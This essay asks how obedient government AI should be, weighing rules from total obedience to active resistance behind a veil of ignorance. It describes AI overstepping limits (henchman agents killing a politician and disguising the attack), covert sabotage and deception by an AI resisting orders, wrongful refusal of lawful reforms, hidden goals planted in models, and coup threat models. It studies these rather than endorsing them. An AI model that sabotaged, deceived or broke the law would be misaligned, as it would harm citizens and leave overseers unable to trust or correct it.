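# Choosing how obedient government AI should be without knowing who will command it

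## The question and the argument in brief

Governments are starting to give AI systems work that civil servants, investigators and soldiers have always done. Whoever deploys such a system has to decide which orders it will obey, and this decision is the system's obedience rule. The rule may be set by how a company trains the software, by a contract, by a statute, or by some mixture of these. The orders come from an officeholder, meaning the president, minister or other elected or appointed person the system serves.

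A government AI system may outlast the officeholders who command it. It could serve a would-be autocrat, meaning an officeholder of any party who tries to escape removal by elections, courts or the legislature. It could also serve or obstruct a legitimate reformer, who seeks large changes lawfully and remains removable. One argument holds that, because of this uncertainty, people should choose the rule for how obedient the system is as if they did not know which party or leader will command it. Philosophers call this device a veil of ignorance, a phrase John Rawls made famous.

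### An official's work, done by software

Governments have so far handed only part of their work to AI. The Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15% of the total, in an AI-led efficiency drive that exempts the police and defence, though experts caution that many of the tasks are still hard to automate (The Straits Times, *Can AI replace government jobs?*, 2026). In the United States, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million (Foundation for American Innovation, *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*). AI also has a growing part in rulemaking, the process by which US agencies write binding regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. Meanwhile, staff cuts are leaving fewer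 people who might check the output. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes the word "untenable" from an IT official at the US Agriculture Department.

An AI agent can act on its own, unlike software that drafts a memo and leaves the decision to a person. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* describes current agents as compound systems in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is the "executive center" that directs the rest. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) sketch how such agents could work in a criminal case. Agents working as investigators apply for a search warrant, then gather digital evidence, perhaps by hacking into the suspect's devices. They pass the evidence to agents working as prosecutors, which prepare the complaint and later pleadings. Human lawyers approve and file the papers.

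In that sketch people are still at the end of the chain, which matters a good deal. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a "phase shift" after which a leader no longer needs the cooperation of officials and soldiers, because AI can replace them outright instead of only assisting them.

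### Where obedience gets built in

AI companies write model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave, and then train the model to match. This includes training it to refuse some requests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize power with AI, recommends that these specs include rules against helping with a coup.

The agency that operates the system then adds its own standing instructions, usually in ordinary language. These are far easier to change. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, warned that a government could make an automated welfare programme favour one group over another "with a single prompt change". The 2026 post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* similarly warns of a bureaucracy loyal to whoever controls the models' training or prompting.

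Contracts can rule out particular uses, though the two sides may fight over the terms, as the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026 over military use of the company's Claude models. A contract is weak if the company cannot see what its customer does. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, which leaves the company no record to check. Legislatures can also set limits through funding, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only on condition that they follow the law.

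Access controls determine who may command the system, whether a sensitive order needs a second person's approval, and whether anyone can use a version without the trained refusals. The last is easy to overlook, but the public model's refusals protect nobody if a minister can demand a version without them.

These layers can contradict each other or leave a gap. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a military buys robots whose developers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specified which should take priority in a conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. A model may also have learned a different rule from the written one. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors who had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts)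 and its training data found the goal, but the team that could only question the model did not.

### Why people disobey, and why software might not

The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant carries out a superior's order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions", as quoted in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). Real civil servants fall short of this ideal. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a 2026 research agenda by a group of legal scholars, explains why in the United States. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, and those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president. Civil servants also have political and moral commitments that may lead them to resist a lawful order they find repugnant.

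The size of the civil service also matters. Schneier and Sanders compare it to ballast, because so many people who stay so long are hard to redirect. Authoritarian governments have therefore had to recruit on a huge scale. In East Germany, according to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, one percent of the population informed for the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. A few people in the right positions can also prevent harm by refusing orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought's policy paper credits them with probably preventing something worse.

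An AI agent has no career, pension or fear of prison. The Lawfare scholars expect developers to optimise government systems for obedience to their principals (the people the systems act for), and ultimately to the president, unless the law requires otherwise. They write that such agents "may be perfectly obedient". *AI-Enabled Coups* expects AI not to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make it respect law and ethics, especially in government. But it warns that leaders will push hard for loyalty, and that a war or an emergency will help them succeed. These forecasts are closer than they look. Companies already train commercial models to refuse some requests, so the technology does not require perfect obedience. Someone therefore has to choose how disobedient government AI should be, a choice nobody made for human bureaucracies.

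The amount of resistance that human officials gave their leaders was not obviously right. Such resistance slows legitimate reformers as well as would-be autocrats, and the Lawfare scholars acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on a president.

### Four changes in the executive branch

The Lawfare agenda lists four ways AI could weaken existing checks. Only one, lower resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders, bears directly on obedience, because that resistance determines whether a bad order takes effect.

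The remaining changes affect what people can do after an abuse. Scandals would come to light less often. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside government spoke up, but developers will build government AI to keep secrets. Officials who know this may route their most controversial business through it. Government could also act too fast for the courts. A judge can halt an unlawful programme while it is under way, but if coordinated agents finish the job first, the injured citizen can only seek a remedy, which is harder to get, particularly against the federal government. Finally, it would be harder to tell who did what, because an agent that breaks into a rival politician's accounts need not reveal whose agent it is, whereas people can generally verify whether a man at the door is a federal officer.

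All this is a hypothesis about where the technology leads, and the scholars present it as one. Forethought's policy paper offers a fair reply on leaks: AI agents create records automatically, and other AI systems can search them for suspicious conduct. In principle, that makes the agents easier to audit than people. But somebody has to require the records and give an outsider the right to read them.

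The scholars then ask which reforms would let future presidents use AI in ways that earn the trust of "even their most strident opponents" and of large majorities of Americans. This comes close to the veil test, but a president's fiercest opponents might be happy with an AI that refused everything the president asked. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be a supporter waiting for the president to carry out a programme that won an election, so they must also count such refusal as a failure.

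### Two ways to get it wrong

Wrongful obedience is the error of carrying out an order that helps someone illegitimately seize or entrench power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of AI agents at the US tax authority that select political opponents for audit. The agents leave no record of a conscious decision to discriminate, so the victims have little evidence to bring to court. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose law-following AI, which serves its principal loyally but refuses to break a defined body of law.

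Wrongful refusal means declining or blocking a legitimate order. In a hypothetical case, a new government wins an election on a promise to merge two benefit schemes, and parliament passes the law. The agency's AI refuses to make the change because its developers taught it to treat sudden changes to millions of payments as a sign of abuse, and the clerks who could once have done it by hand left years ago.

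Schneier and Sanders write that AI could let new leaders quickly carry out their voters' wishes, but that it could also go very badly under an authoritarian.

### The premises

Several writers have stated parts of the veil argument outright. *AI-Enabled Coups* comes nearest. It invokes the veil of ignorance by name and claims that, seen from there, firm safeguards against such coups are in the interest of everyone, including the people who now hold the most power. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, tells readers to assume that they will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and to design a government that survives it. A minor essay, *Beyond Capture*, uses Rawls's veil as a test for American AI policy, though its target is the influence of interested parties over the rules. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, has no veil but builds a formal model around the same predicament,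 in which a government automates its administration without knowing who will inherit it. None of these works contains the whole argument. Pieced together from them, it runs:

1. An obedience rule outlasts the people who write it.
2. Those people cannot know who will later command the system.
3. Both errors are possible, wrongful obedience and wrongful refusal.
4. The two errors differ in how much harm they do and in how far anyone can undo it.
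5. So the authors of the rule should choose one that they would accept under any officeholder.

The premise that rules outlast the people who write them is an empirical claim, and Peterson's model gives it some support. In the model, legislators and administrators first set safeguards, then institutions adopt AI under pressure to modernise, and then a successor takes over whatever they built. Under the model's assumptions, a burst of automation can outlive the pressure that caused it, because later democratic governments inherit procedures that they cannot easily cut back. This result is derived from the model, not observed in any actual government. Schneier and Sanders give a reason to doubt the premise: swapping one AI for another, or rewriting its instructions, would be much simpler than replacing tens of thousands of officials. Both can be right, because statutes, procurement rules and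 office procedures tend to persist, while a new minister may change a prompt almost immediately. The premise therefore holds only for the parts of the rule that a successor cannot quietly edit.

Uncertainty about who will command the AI in the future is also empirical. In Peterson's model, the successor is autocratic with probability δ and democratic with probability 1 − δ, where δ is strictly between 0 and 1. Fisher instead advises planning on a tyrant's arrival. A designer who plans only for the tyrant will accept almost any amount of wrongful refusal, while one who works with a probability must also consider the harm refusal does in the years when the officeholder is legitimate.

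Peterson's model also shows why both errors are real risks. It divides everything an executive might do into clearly permissible actions, clearly impermissible ones and a contested set between them, which exists because no constitution or statute classifies every case in advance. A well-made rule could avoid both errors outside the contested set, but within it a strict rule will stop some legitimate orders and a lax one will let some abuses through. Writing the rule more precisely does not necessarily help, because a successor acting in bad faith can study a stable boundary and revise each request until it passes.

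The comparison of harms is partly empirical and partly moral. How long a usurper could stay in power is an empirical question, and *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that it could be indefinitely, because a ruler with an AI workforce no longer depends on human supporters who might defect. How much weight to give a thwarted election promise in comparison is a moral question. The two harms are also connected. The same study warns that overcautious rules greatly reduce productivity, which makes them easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Enough wrongful refusals could therefore give such a leader an excuse to stop government AI from refusing any orders.

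The final step is a moral one that the facts alone do not establish. A party that expects to win the next four elections could accept every earlier step and still prefer an AI that does whatever the officeholder wants. One answer appeals to fairness, because expecting to benefit from a rule does not justify imposing it on everyone else. Davidson appeals to self-interest. No small group has complete control at present, so everyone has a reason to stop anyone else from taking it. His argument does not depend on agreement about justice, so it is easier to sell to politicians, but it fails for anyone who becomes confident of being in charge.

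## Step one: decide what the chooser may know

A party that feels sure of winning may know less about its prospects than it thinks. Some versions of the veil of ignorance are based on this uncertainty and others on fairness, and the two kinds can lead to different rules for how obedient the AI should be.

### Three versions of the veil

The best-known version comes from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society when "no one knows his place in society". Rawls's veil also hides their race, sex, wealth, talents, religion and values, and even the history of the society they will live in. The choosers keep general knowledge, such as how markets work and how people tend to behave, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains.

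Rawls expected people in this position to follow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as if an enemy were going to decide where each of them ended up. He thought this made sense when people can hardly estimate the probabilities, would be content with what the cautious choice guarantees, and could not accept the worst that the alternatives might bring. It also mattered to him that the choice is final. He did not recommend maximin for ordinary life.

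A follower of Rawls would therefore judge each obedience rule by the worst position it could leave anyone in. To decide how obedient the AI should be, they would have to compare two bad positions. The obvious one is that of a dissident under a ruler whom nobody can remove, which favours an AI that refuses readily. The other is that of a destitute person whose only hope is a reform that the AI blocks.

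The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in 1953, a few years before Rawls, and thought maximin was irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he described a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires the New Yorker to take the tedious job, however unlikely the crash and however good the job in Chicago.

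Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone, which is 1/*n* in a society of *n* people. The chooser then picks the arrangement with the highest expected benefit, which is also the one with the highest average benefit across the population. For government AI, this means weighing both errors by how likely they are and how much harm they do, including the small frustrations of ordinary years. The officeholder's own convenience hardly counts. In a country of 50 million people, the chooser has one chance in 50 million of being the prime minister, and a far larger chance of being someone who needs the prime minister's orders carried out or stopped.

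Rawls objected to using probabilities that had no evidence behind them. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid it. If someone is offered a free bet on either side of the next election, their choice shows which result they think is at least as likely. In the same way, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men really disagreed about moral ideals, not decision theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between theirs, giving the worst off extra weight but not absolute priority. Weithman, in *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that her version of the thought experiment gives people behind the veil information that its underlying ideals rule out.

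More important for politics, Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants and counts all of it, whereas Rawls's veil hides people's actual desires because an unjust society may have shaped them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racial prejudice in a segregated society. Suppose many of a president's supporters would enjoy seeing the tax authority audit the other party. Harsanyi's average, at least in this simple form, counts their enjoyment in favour of an AI that obeys an order to carry out the audit, while Rawls would give that enjoyment no weight.

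In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people writing a constitution are already uncertain how it will affect them, so nobody has to ask them to forget anything. The constitution will govern a long chain of decisions, and nobody can predict who will win each one. Buchanan and Tullock compared these people to players agreeing on the rules of a game before it starts. No player knows which rules will help them in a particular round, so each does best by choosing rules that suit the average player.

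Buchanan and Tullock's chooser weighs the harm that other people's decisions may do to them against the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. As the rules require more people to agree before the government acts, the expected harm falls and the time and bargaining rise. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. Buchanan and Tullock were writing about voting, but the idea carries over fairly well. An AI that obeys a single officeholder exposes everyone else to that person's decisions, while one that demands several approvals slows the government down. Buchanan and Tullock also expected people to want stricter rules where the government could take away rights or property, and looser ones for routine services. By that reasoning, how obedient government AI is should depend on the task. It might pay pensions on one official's instruction but require several approvals before it helps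 to arrest anyone.

### What to hide and what to keep

None of these writers had government AI in mind, and Rawls's veil hides too much for this purpose. People who knew nothing of their country's history or institutions could not judge how likely a would-be autocrat is, or whether the courts would stop one. Rawls allowed for this. He imagined that people would first choose their basic principles and then hold a constitutional convention, where "they now know the relevant general facts about their society" (quoted in the study guide SuperSummary). Choosing an obedience rule is much more like writing a constitution than like choosing the first principles of justice.

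A veil adapted to this problem would hide which party will hold office and who will lead it. It would also hide the chooser's own politics, because someone who knows they want lower taxes or open borders will tend to see a leader who promises them as a legitimate reformer. It would leave three kinds of fact in view:

- **Base rates.** These include how often elected leaders have tried to escape removal, how often they succeeded, and how often officials have obstructed lawful reforms.
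- **Institutions.** It matters whether courts can act quickly, whether the legislature controls the money, and whether anyone besides the officeholder can correct the AI.
- **What the AI can do.** A rule that depends on recognising an illegal order is useless if the system cannot recognise one.

Because the chooser still knows the base rates, this veil is closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's. But the chooser need not adopt Harsanyi's average. Rawls came to think that ignorance of probabilities played only a minor part in his case for caution, and that it mattered more whether the cautious option was acceptable and the alternatives intolerable. On those grounds, a chooser who knows the odds of autocracy may still refuse to risk it.

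A general fact can also identify a party without naming it. For example, a rule might require the AI to seek a judge's approval for orders from any prime minister who founded their own party. Everyone in the country may know whom the rule means, even though it names no one. Rawls excluded such rules by requiring that principles of justice contain no proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out particular people. An obedience rule that passes this test will refer to what officeholders do, such as ordering the police to ignore a court, rather than who they are.

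### How long the rule lasts

Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on the rule lasting. Suppose your opponents have a probability *p* of winning each election, and the rule stays in force for *n* elections. If the results are independent, the chance that they win at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four elections and an even chance each time, this is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

| Opponents' chance at each election | One election | Four elections | Eight elections |
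|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% |

If a party's opponents have only a 30% chance of winning each election, there is still a 76% chance that they will win at least one of those four elections and command the system. A party with a 90% chance of winning each time can feel safer, but over eight elections it is more likely than not to lose at least once.

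The figures are too high because real elections are not independent. A party that wins one election often has an advantage in the next. In the extreme case where the first result decides all the others, the 94% for four elections falls to 50%. The formula also assumes that the elections will take place and that the loser will leave office, but a would-be autocrat may use an obedient AI to cancel elections or stay in power after losing.

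The chance of getting an autocrat is lower than 94%, since most opponents are not autocrats. If one in 20 winners were a would-be autocrat, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least one would win in four elections would be about 19%. A chooser needs to know which of these two risks an argument is based on.

The self-interested case for restraint mostly fails if each government can rewrite the rule. Suppose your party trains the government's AI to refuse certain orders, but your opponents would keep this rule only one time in ten when they took office. The chance that the rule ever restrains them falls from 94% to about 9%. They would, however, keep a rule that made the AI obey them. Restraint therefore limits your party while it governs and gives it almost no protection afterwards, so a selfish party might as well choose obedience.

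Buchanan and Tullock avoided this problem by assuming that everyone must agree on a constitution before it takes effect, which stops anyone from slipping in rules that favour their own side. But a minister who can change an AI's instructions needs nobody's agreement. People will therefore be really uncertain about who will benefit only if the rule is hard to change or takes effect after a delay. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has studied such delays in constitutions. Rawls's argument holds either way, because an unfair rule is unfair even if it lasts only one term.

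### Whether the veil changes what people choose

There is some experimental evidence that it does. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group with three bots, which participants in most of the studies believed were people. Some group members had much richer fields than others. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, which was either to help whoever had the worst fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others found out afterwards.

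In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. Their odds of doing so were 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew their field. The two largest studies, with almost 900 participants each, gave ratios of 2.6 and 2.2, which are more reliable than the 9.3 from a study of 239 people.

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In one of the large studies, they looked at people who had chosen to help the worst off and would now gain by switching. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, so it did not simply make participants more stubborn.

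In the first study, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices. Among people behind the veil, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about half of the variation in what they had chosen. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for at most 2.5%. However, people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

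The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that people need to see a principle spelled out before they reason about it morally. If that is right, officials should present an obedience rule to legislators in plain language rather than as a table of settings. But the study had only 235 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

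Harvesting trees is very different from commanding a government, and the researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that the results might change with other uses of AI. The small role of political orientation is also only weakly encouraging, since neither party has a position on how to harvest trees. The participants did not know which field they would get, whereas legislators know which party they belong to and can only pretend otherwise. The experiments therefore support Buchanan and Tullock's reliance on real uncertainty better than they support asking legislators to imagine it.

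Opinion surveys show how people judge presidential power when they know who holds it. In *Political Regimes and Institutional Support*, Reeves and Rogowski (2022) questioned the same 841 Americans in October 2016, under Barack Obama, and in May 2017, under Donald Trump. About six in ten gave the same answer both times on whether presidents should be able to make policy without Congress, or appoint judges without the Senate. Most people opposed both powers under both presidents. They conclude that attitudes to presidential power are surprisingly stable, and their earlier article, *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency*, also found low and stable support for such powers.

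But they also asked a third question, the closest to commanding a government's AI, which was whether the president should decide how agencies carry out the laws that Congress passes. Only 46% gave the same answer both times. Over seven months, agreement fell from 55% to 30% among Democrats and rose from 23% to 47% among Republicans. A crisis does not seem to override party loyalty. Lowande and Rogowski ran an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Political Science Now's *Unlimited Executive Authority?* reports that people's views of executive power depended on their party and not on how serious they thought the pandemic was.

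Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether voters would punish a politician for undemocratic behaviour. They showed a national sample pairs of invented candidates, some of whom held positions that violated democratic principles. Such a position reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7% on average, but by only 3.5% in contests that resembled real elections. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over it, although the vast majority could tell undemocratic practices from democratic ones. Republicans and Democrats both punished the other party's candidates more than their own, to about the same degree.

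A real election gave similar results. On the eve of a 2017 vote in Montana, one of the main candidates for Congress assaulted a journalist, after many people had voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared the postal votes with those cast on election day and found that only politically moderate precincts punished the candidate.

Together, these studies give a good reason to hide the party from the chooser. Many people have steady views about presidential power, but those whose views shift tend to shift in favour of their own side. None of the studies covered how obedient a government's AI should be, so it is still a reasonable guess, not a finding, that hiding the party would change that choice.

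### The objection that nobody agreed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. A president whose AI has refused an order could similarly object that they never actually agreed to the rule, even if they would have accepted it behind a veil of ignorance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Rawls's behalf that the thought experiment creates no new duties. It helps people work out what their existing beliefs commit them to. Someone may already believe that the winner of an election should be able to carry out their programme, and that the losers must get a fair chance to win the next one. Behind the veil, they have to apply both beliefs to their opponents as well as to themselves. If they reject the resulting rule, they have to give up one of the beliefs or explain why their own side is an exception.

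This reply does not help with someone who never held those beliefs, and it does not give the rule legal force, which has to come from a statute, a contract or some other actual decision. Dworkin's objection is weaker against Buchanan and Tullock, who want people to actually agree while they are still uncertain. If both parties vote for an obedience rule before an election whose result neither can predict, the eventual winner has consented to it in the ordinary way.

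### If one party is more dangerous

The veil may also hide something important. Suppose that 10% of one party's leaders are would-be autocrats, compared with 2% of the other's, and that each party wins half the time. A chooser who cannot see the difference will plan for the average, 6%. The resulting rule may be too lax when the more dangerous party governs and too strict when the other one does. *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice from Oklahoma State University, concedes more generally that the veil on its own leads people to ignore the real world too much, but defends it as a way of correcting for bias.

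Bias is a serious problem because somebody has to decide which party is dangerous. Graham and Svolik's results suggest that each side would name the other. If the government of the day decided, it could set strict limits on the AI's obedience to its opponents and none on obedience to itself, and claim to be protecting democracy. Parties also change, so an estimate that was accurate when the rule was written may be wrong three elections later.

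Even if the chooser does not know which party will command the AI, the AI can still respond to what that party's leaders do. For example, it can refuse to help anyone postpone an election unlawfully. If one party's leaders give such orders five times as often, the AI will refuse them five times as often, without anyone having to predict it. This works only for abuses that the AI can recognise from the order and its circumstances. An autocrat who takes small, apparently lawful steps may not trigger a refusal, and then knowing the party's record would have helped.

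Inequality of power is harder to deal with than inequality of danger. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that their theory has little relevance to a society with a sharp class, racial or religious divide if one side can count on a permanent and dominant coalition. Assuming again that elections are independent, a party with a 95% chance of winning each one has an 81% chance of winning four in a row, so it has little to fear from an obedient AI. Buchanan and Tullock thought economic self-interest would never lead such a group to give everyone else an equal share in government, though other reasons might.

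## Step two: list the degrees of obedience

People behind the veil need some rules to choose between. Legal scholars, AI companies and researchers who study coups have each put forward a few. Combined, and arranged roughly from the most obedient to the least, they are:

1. Obey everything. The AI carries out any order the officeholder gives.
2. Refuse only plainly unlawful orders. Where there is real doubt about the law, the officeholder gets the benefit of it.
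3. Follow a broad body of law. The AI declines orders that would probably break, for example, the constitution or the criminal law.
4. Refuse only to help someone seize or entrench power. The AI carries out everything else, including some illegal orders.
5. Refuse and report. The AI declines an order and tells a court or the legislature about it.
6. Require several people to authorise grave orders. When the stakes are high, the AI does not act on one person's word.
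7. Resist actively. The AI hinders orders that it judges to be wrong, by delay, concealment or sabotage.

The ranking is rough because the rules differ in kind as well as in strictness. Suppose a ruling party passes a law that postpones the next election by ten years, and the constitution does not forbid it. An AI that follows the law would help with the postponement. An AI that refuses only to entrench power would not, although it obeys more orders in most other cases. A government could also combine the rules, for instance by requiring a second signature on top of any of the others.

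### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

The most detailed work concerns the third rule. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, contrasts an AI that follows the law with an "AI henchman". Both are loyal, meaning they consistently act for their principal's benefit and follow the principal's instructions. But the henchman treats the law only as a source of risk to the principal. It may keep most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler drives under the speed limit to avoid being stopped, but it breaks a law when doing so would benefit the principal on balance. A law-following AI refuses to break the law even if nobody would find out.

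The two might behave almost identically where the courts are honest and the police are vigorous. They behave differently when the principal has little fear of punishment, as is the case for a head of government with legal immunity and the power to pardon. One of the article's scenarios is set in 2032, when a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents look up his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. The order goes through an AI adviser, so no human officer has to agree to pass it on.

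O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy market for AI henchmen unless the law intervenes, because every legal limit is "a tax on the principal's goals". They think most people would be horrified to learn that their AI had done serious harm on their behalf. But many ordinary customers might be happy for an agent to cut a few corners, and so might governments, including well-meaning ones that are sure they would never abuse the extra freedom.

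The idea that an agent should obey only within the law is old. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions and cannot escape liability by pointing to their orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. The extent of civil servants' right to refuse such orders is unclear.

### Which laws, and how much legal risk

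A law-following AI would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, along with basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They care much less about jaywalking, and they leave the exact list open. They want the AI to read the law in ordinary language, instead of having programmers translate statutes into code as earlier scholars imagined. It would also keep up with changes in the law and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

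Using existing law appeals to someone who does not know which party will be in charge, because neither party has to trust the politics of the company that built the AI. The article gives the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse people when users asked for German soldiers of 1943. Critics concluded that Google was building its employees' liberal views into its products. A statute has at least passed through a legislature where both parties sit. Courts can also settle disagreements about what a statute means, but not about what is ethical.

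But an autocrat can also gain control of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that in an autocracy, an AI that rigorously follows the law could become a tool of repression, for example by reporting dissidents. Their proposal protects people only while the would-be autocrat cannot rewrite the laws on the list. That is a reason to include the constitution, which is usually harder to amend than a statute.

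The authors would let the AI take some legal risk by sometimes doing things it thinks may be illegal. Nobody can predict with certainty how a court will apply a law to new facts, and some disobedience of the law is probably necessary for it to develop. They do not propose a figure for this risk, but the AI could, for example, estimate the probability that an order is illegal and refuse if the estimate exceeds a threshold *t*. If *t* is 5%, the AI will refuse many orders that a court would have upheld, while at 95% it will refuse only plainly unlawful orders, which is the second rule on the list. Lowering *t* reduces wrongful obedience but increases wrongful refusal. The threshold could vary by task, and a sensible rule might set it lower for an arrest than for a change to a form.

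Even an AI that is good at legal reasoning needs to know whose reading of the law counts. If it relies on its own, it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, and in a government with thousands of copies of the same AI, all of them would act on it at once. Alternatively, the AI could predict what a court would decide, which leaves the final decision to human judges. In making that prediction, it would have to disregard factors such as its ability to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or talk the president into a pardon. Prediction also fails for the many rules that bind the executive but are unlikely ever to come before a court.

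American presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, a power they usually delegate to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If the AI must accept these interpretations, a president with a compliant lawyer could get it to treat almost any order as lawful. But if it may reject them, software could overrule an elected government's legal position. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as an open question, and it is probably the hardest one for their proposal.

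Giving courts the final say could also concentrate power. A single district judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following AI in the country, so one mistaken decision could stop an entire reform programme by either party. The article suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random nationwide. It also warns that an AI trying to please its principal without breaking the law has a strong incentive to find loopholes, and may exploit them before legislators can close them.

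### Duties without rights

Human officials who break the law can be prosecuted or sued, but it is not obvious what an AI could face. In the article's example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. Under current American law, he can sue the warden and will probably receive compensation. If an AI warden did this, he would have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the medical staff were tricked, and the state in the example has immunity.

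O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", attributing an agent's actions to the agent itself and imposing duties on it without giving it any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights and few duties. Critics say that an AI is a tool, and that people should blame the stabber and not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They also insist that the AI's duties would not excuse its makers and users, who would have their own duty to ensure that it follows the law.

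Many legal duties depend on a person's state of mind, and scholars disagree about whether an AI can have one. One proposal is for courts to infer an intention from the instructions the AI received or the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Another is for the law to drop the mental element and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. Under that test, an AI that audits a list of opposition donors would breach a duty not to discriminate if a reasonable tax official would have seen what the list was for, whether or not the AI "intended" to discriminate.

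None of this helps the prisoner much. The AI has no money and fears no punishment, so its duty won't get him compensation unless the legislature also gives him a right to sue the government, as the authors suggest Congress could do. But the people who build and buy the AI can learn from the duty what it must be able to do before it is deployed.

### Proof before deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to deploy an AI for sensitive work only if it has first reached a minimum score on a test of how reliably it follows the law. They compare this with the rules that generally keep people with felony convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces. They would also consider the harsher penalty of making any official action by an untested AI legally void.

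Testing first makes more sense in government than in most businesses. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful, but immunity protects governments and their officials from many lawsuits. A buyer also can't rely on the developer's word, because developers may sincerely train an AI to follow the law and still fail. Current training methods offer no strong guarantee. The main drawback of testing is delay. The authors accept that a slow or burdensome test could weaken the state by keeping useful AI out of it, and say only that they are optimistic about designing a test that avoids this.

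### Refusing, reporting and resisting

Suppose a court has halted a benefits programme and a minister orders the AI to keep running it. If the AI refuses, it tells the minister that it will not take part. The minister can then argue with it, ask human officials to do the work, or have engineers change the system. If the AI actively resists, it might agree to the order and then quietly corrupt the payment files, or stall for weeks while inventing technical faults.

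For someone behind the veil, this difference matters most when the AI is wrong, for example when it mistakes a legitimate reformer for a would-be autocrat. If it refuses openly, the reformer at least knows what has happened and can try to correct it. But if it resists in secret, the reformer may not find out why nothing works, and voters can't remove an AI that runs the country its own way.

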